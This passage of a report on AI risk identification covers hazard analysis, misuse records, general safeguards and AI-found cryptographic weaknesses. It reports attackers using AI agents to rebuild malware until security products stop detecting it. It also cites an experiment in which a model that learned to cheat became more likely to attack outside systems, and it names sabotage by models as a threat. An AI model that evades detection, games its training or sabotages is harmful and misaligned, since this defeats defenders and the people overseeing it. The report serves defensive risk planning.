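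For failures with no single cause, Chin suggests Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering method. Analysts list every command a controller can give. For each command, they ask what happens if the controller gives it when it shouldn't, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or stops giving it too soon. At the water utility, this would identify the silenced alarm without anyone imagining a criminal or a scheming model.

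Analysts can also start with the systems that must not fail. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin et al., 2018) describes a catastrophe by the critical system that breaks down, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. Its critical systems range from the planet's chemical cycles to human bodies and the technology that societies rely on. An AI developer could ask how its models might contribute to a breakdown in food supply, payments or drinking water. This method is good for finding scenarios in which nobody intends harm, but it produces far too many scenarios because a widely used model affects almost everything.

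Surveys are better suited to sorting threats than to finding them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants see how others answered and can then revise theirs. It asked which risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable and who is responsible for dealing with the risks. The question about responsibility could show which threats every organisation leaves to others.

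### Checking the list against real misuse

A developer can also look at what people already do with its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Only biological misuse matches one of the priority threats in Anthropic's August risk report. The other two priority threats, sabotage by models and automated research, would not appear in records of customers' misuse.

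This mismatch does not prove that Anthropic chose badly, because frequent crimes can do limited damage, while a single pandemic could be catastrophic. The details of the cases are more useful than the headings because they can correct a scenario already on a list. For example, Anthropic found a more pronounced risk in the help that attackers get at every stage, from choosing victims to sorting stolen files, than in AI writing exploits, which many commentators worry about most. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. A threshold based on finding unknown software flaws would not measure this kind of help.

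The cases also involved weaker models than most catastrophe scenarios assume. Attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case, which involved distillation, included a Fable or Mythos-class model. Safeguards that a company applies only to its strongest models would have missed nearly all of this activity.

Some cases could have become something larger. Extortionists who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. They wanted money, but someone else might use the same access to switch on thousands of chargers at once and overload a local grid. An analyst could turn that into a new scenario in an afternoon.

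Records like these are selective. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so they do not show what is common. They also include only misuse that the company noticed, which leaves out accidents such as a tired operator typing the wrong chlorine dose. An area with no cases may be safe, or nobody may be monitoring it.

### Safeguards that do not depend on one scenario

No team can build a dedicated safeguard for every scenario it finds, but even a weak general safeguard can help. In the earlier example, better safeguards against the listed scenarios cut the total risk only from 0.25% to 0.21%. A general safeguard that removed 30% of every kind of risk would cut it to 0.175%, and one that removed only 16% would match the 0.21%. However, nobody can measure a figure like the 30%, because much of it concerns threats that nobody has described, so a developer that relies on general safeguards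 knows less precisely what they stop.

Anthropic used staged release for Mythos Preview, and its misuse report is somewhat encouraging, since the only case involving Fable or a Mythos-class model was a distillation case. But Fable had been public for less than three months and had strong filters of its own, so staged release may explain little of this result. Vetted partners are also unlikely to reveal how fraudsters would use a model. And a delay affects every customer, including those who would never misuse the model.

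Identity checks work against many kinds of misuse, but only if the account holder is the person using the account. Anthropic describes a case in which an attacker stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Strict checks also exclude honest people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents, and still admit a dishonest employee of a respectable company.

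Alignment training aims to give a model good habits that carry over to situations its developers never considered. The best evidence that habits carry over concerns bad habits. In the Anthropic experiment, a model that learned to cheat also became more likely to attack outside systems. Good habits may spread in the same way, but the experiment did not test this. Prandi and colleagues warn that training on human feedback can teach a model to refuse obviously harmful requests while hiding deeper problems. They also cite research showing that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's general ability. A developer therefore cannot tell which unlisted threats its training has covered.

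Incident response doesn't require anyone to have forecast the threat, but someone has to notice the problem. Anthropic learned that contractors were misusing an access key only from an outside tip. Practice probably helps, and OpenAI's 2023 framework called for safety drills at least once a year to build "muscle memory" for emergencies. A quick response helps much less when the first harm is irreversible, as with a released virus.

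Social resilience means that people can cope when everything else has failed, as with the water utility's manual fallback. Capabilities-based planning follows similar logic. In cybersecurity, the Russian group's malware keeps changing, so software that recognises known malware does little against it, but an offline backup works against any version. An AI company can't install backups at every hospital. It can pay for some of this work and warn people early, but most of the rest depends on governments and the organisations themselves.

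### The weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in the mathematics that keeps data secret, a danger that fits poorly on existing threat lists. An early sign came in July, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 to find it, after two years of expert review had not. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement, before anyone had put it into use.

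In early November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with human experts, found two weaknesses in an old form of encryption, 1024-bit RSA. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an internal model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. The Record reported that three support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break current US standards, but it expects the attack to improve.

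Other discoveries remain unpublished. According to The Record, some concern cryptography now in use and led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, although the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

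Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's thresholds had named the threat of an AI discovering how to break a cipher. OpenAI's highest cyber level concerns attacks on well-defended systems. A broken cipher might make such attacks possible, but the discovery itself is mathematical. OpenAI's 2023 definition of cyber risk was broad enough to include it, since it covered any loss of confidentiality in computer systems, but the four levels under that definition were all about exploits and hacking operations. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. A coverage audit would probably have missed the gap, because the auditors would have marked "cyberattacks" as covered.

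Starting from critical systems would have worked better. Anyone who asked what banks, hospitals and software updates all depend on would soon have identified encryption. They would also have seen that a late response cannot undo all the harm, because anyone who has stored encrypted messages can read them once someone finds a way to break the encryption.

The threat was also unusual because the dangerous knowledge came from the companies' own research, rather than from a criminal misusing a model or a model escaping. Filters on customers' requests would therefore not have prevented it. More general measures helped: limits on who could see the results, early warning to the government, and a move to new cryptography that was already under way. In the case of HAWK, such research was even beneficial, because the model found the weakness before anyone relied on the system.

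If the new safeguards block all work on breaking ciphers, they will also block much of the work that shows which ciphers are strong. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. That seems right for the long term, but a company would still have to decide how long to hold back a particular attack while people replace the cipher.

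### A procedure for a small team

The supplier of the water utility's assistant could use most of these methods with three people and perhaps a week's work:

1. Write each current scenario on one line, with the actor, the steps, the safeguard that should stop it and the test of that safeguard. Mark every line where the safeguard or the test is missing.
2. Compare the list with the repository's 24 subdomains. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, describe a free tool for exploring MIT's data on risks, real incidents and governance documents. For each blank, write one sentence on why the risk doesn't apply or who else deals with it.
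3. Have two people search separately. One starts with the systems that the product could damage, and the other with the commands that it can give. Compare their lists before discussing them, and use the overlap to estimate how many scenarios both have missed.
4. Read the past year's incidents, including the company's own near misses. For each one, ask what a more capable model or a more malicious person would have done.
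5. Give every new scenario a dedicated safeguard, a general safeguard, a warning sign to watch for or a written rejection. Name the person who watches for each warning sign, and set a date for reviewing each rejection.
6. Show the rejected scenarios to somebody outside the company who has no stake in the release, and publish those that are safe to publish.
7. Repeat the exercise after any serious incident, and whenever the product gains a new kind of customer or control over something new, such as the plant's alarms.
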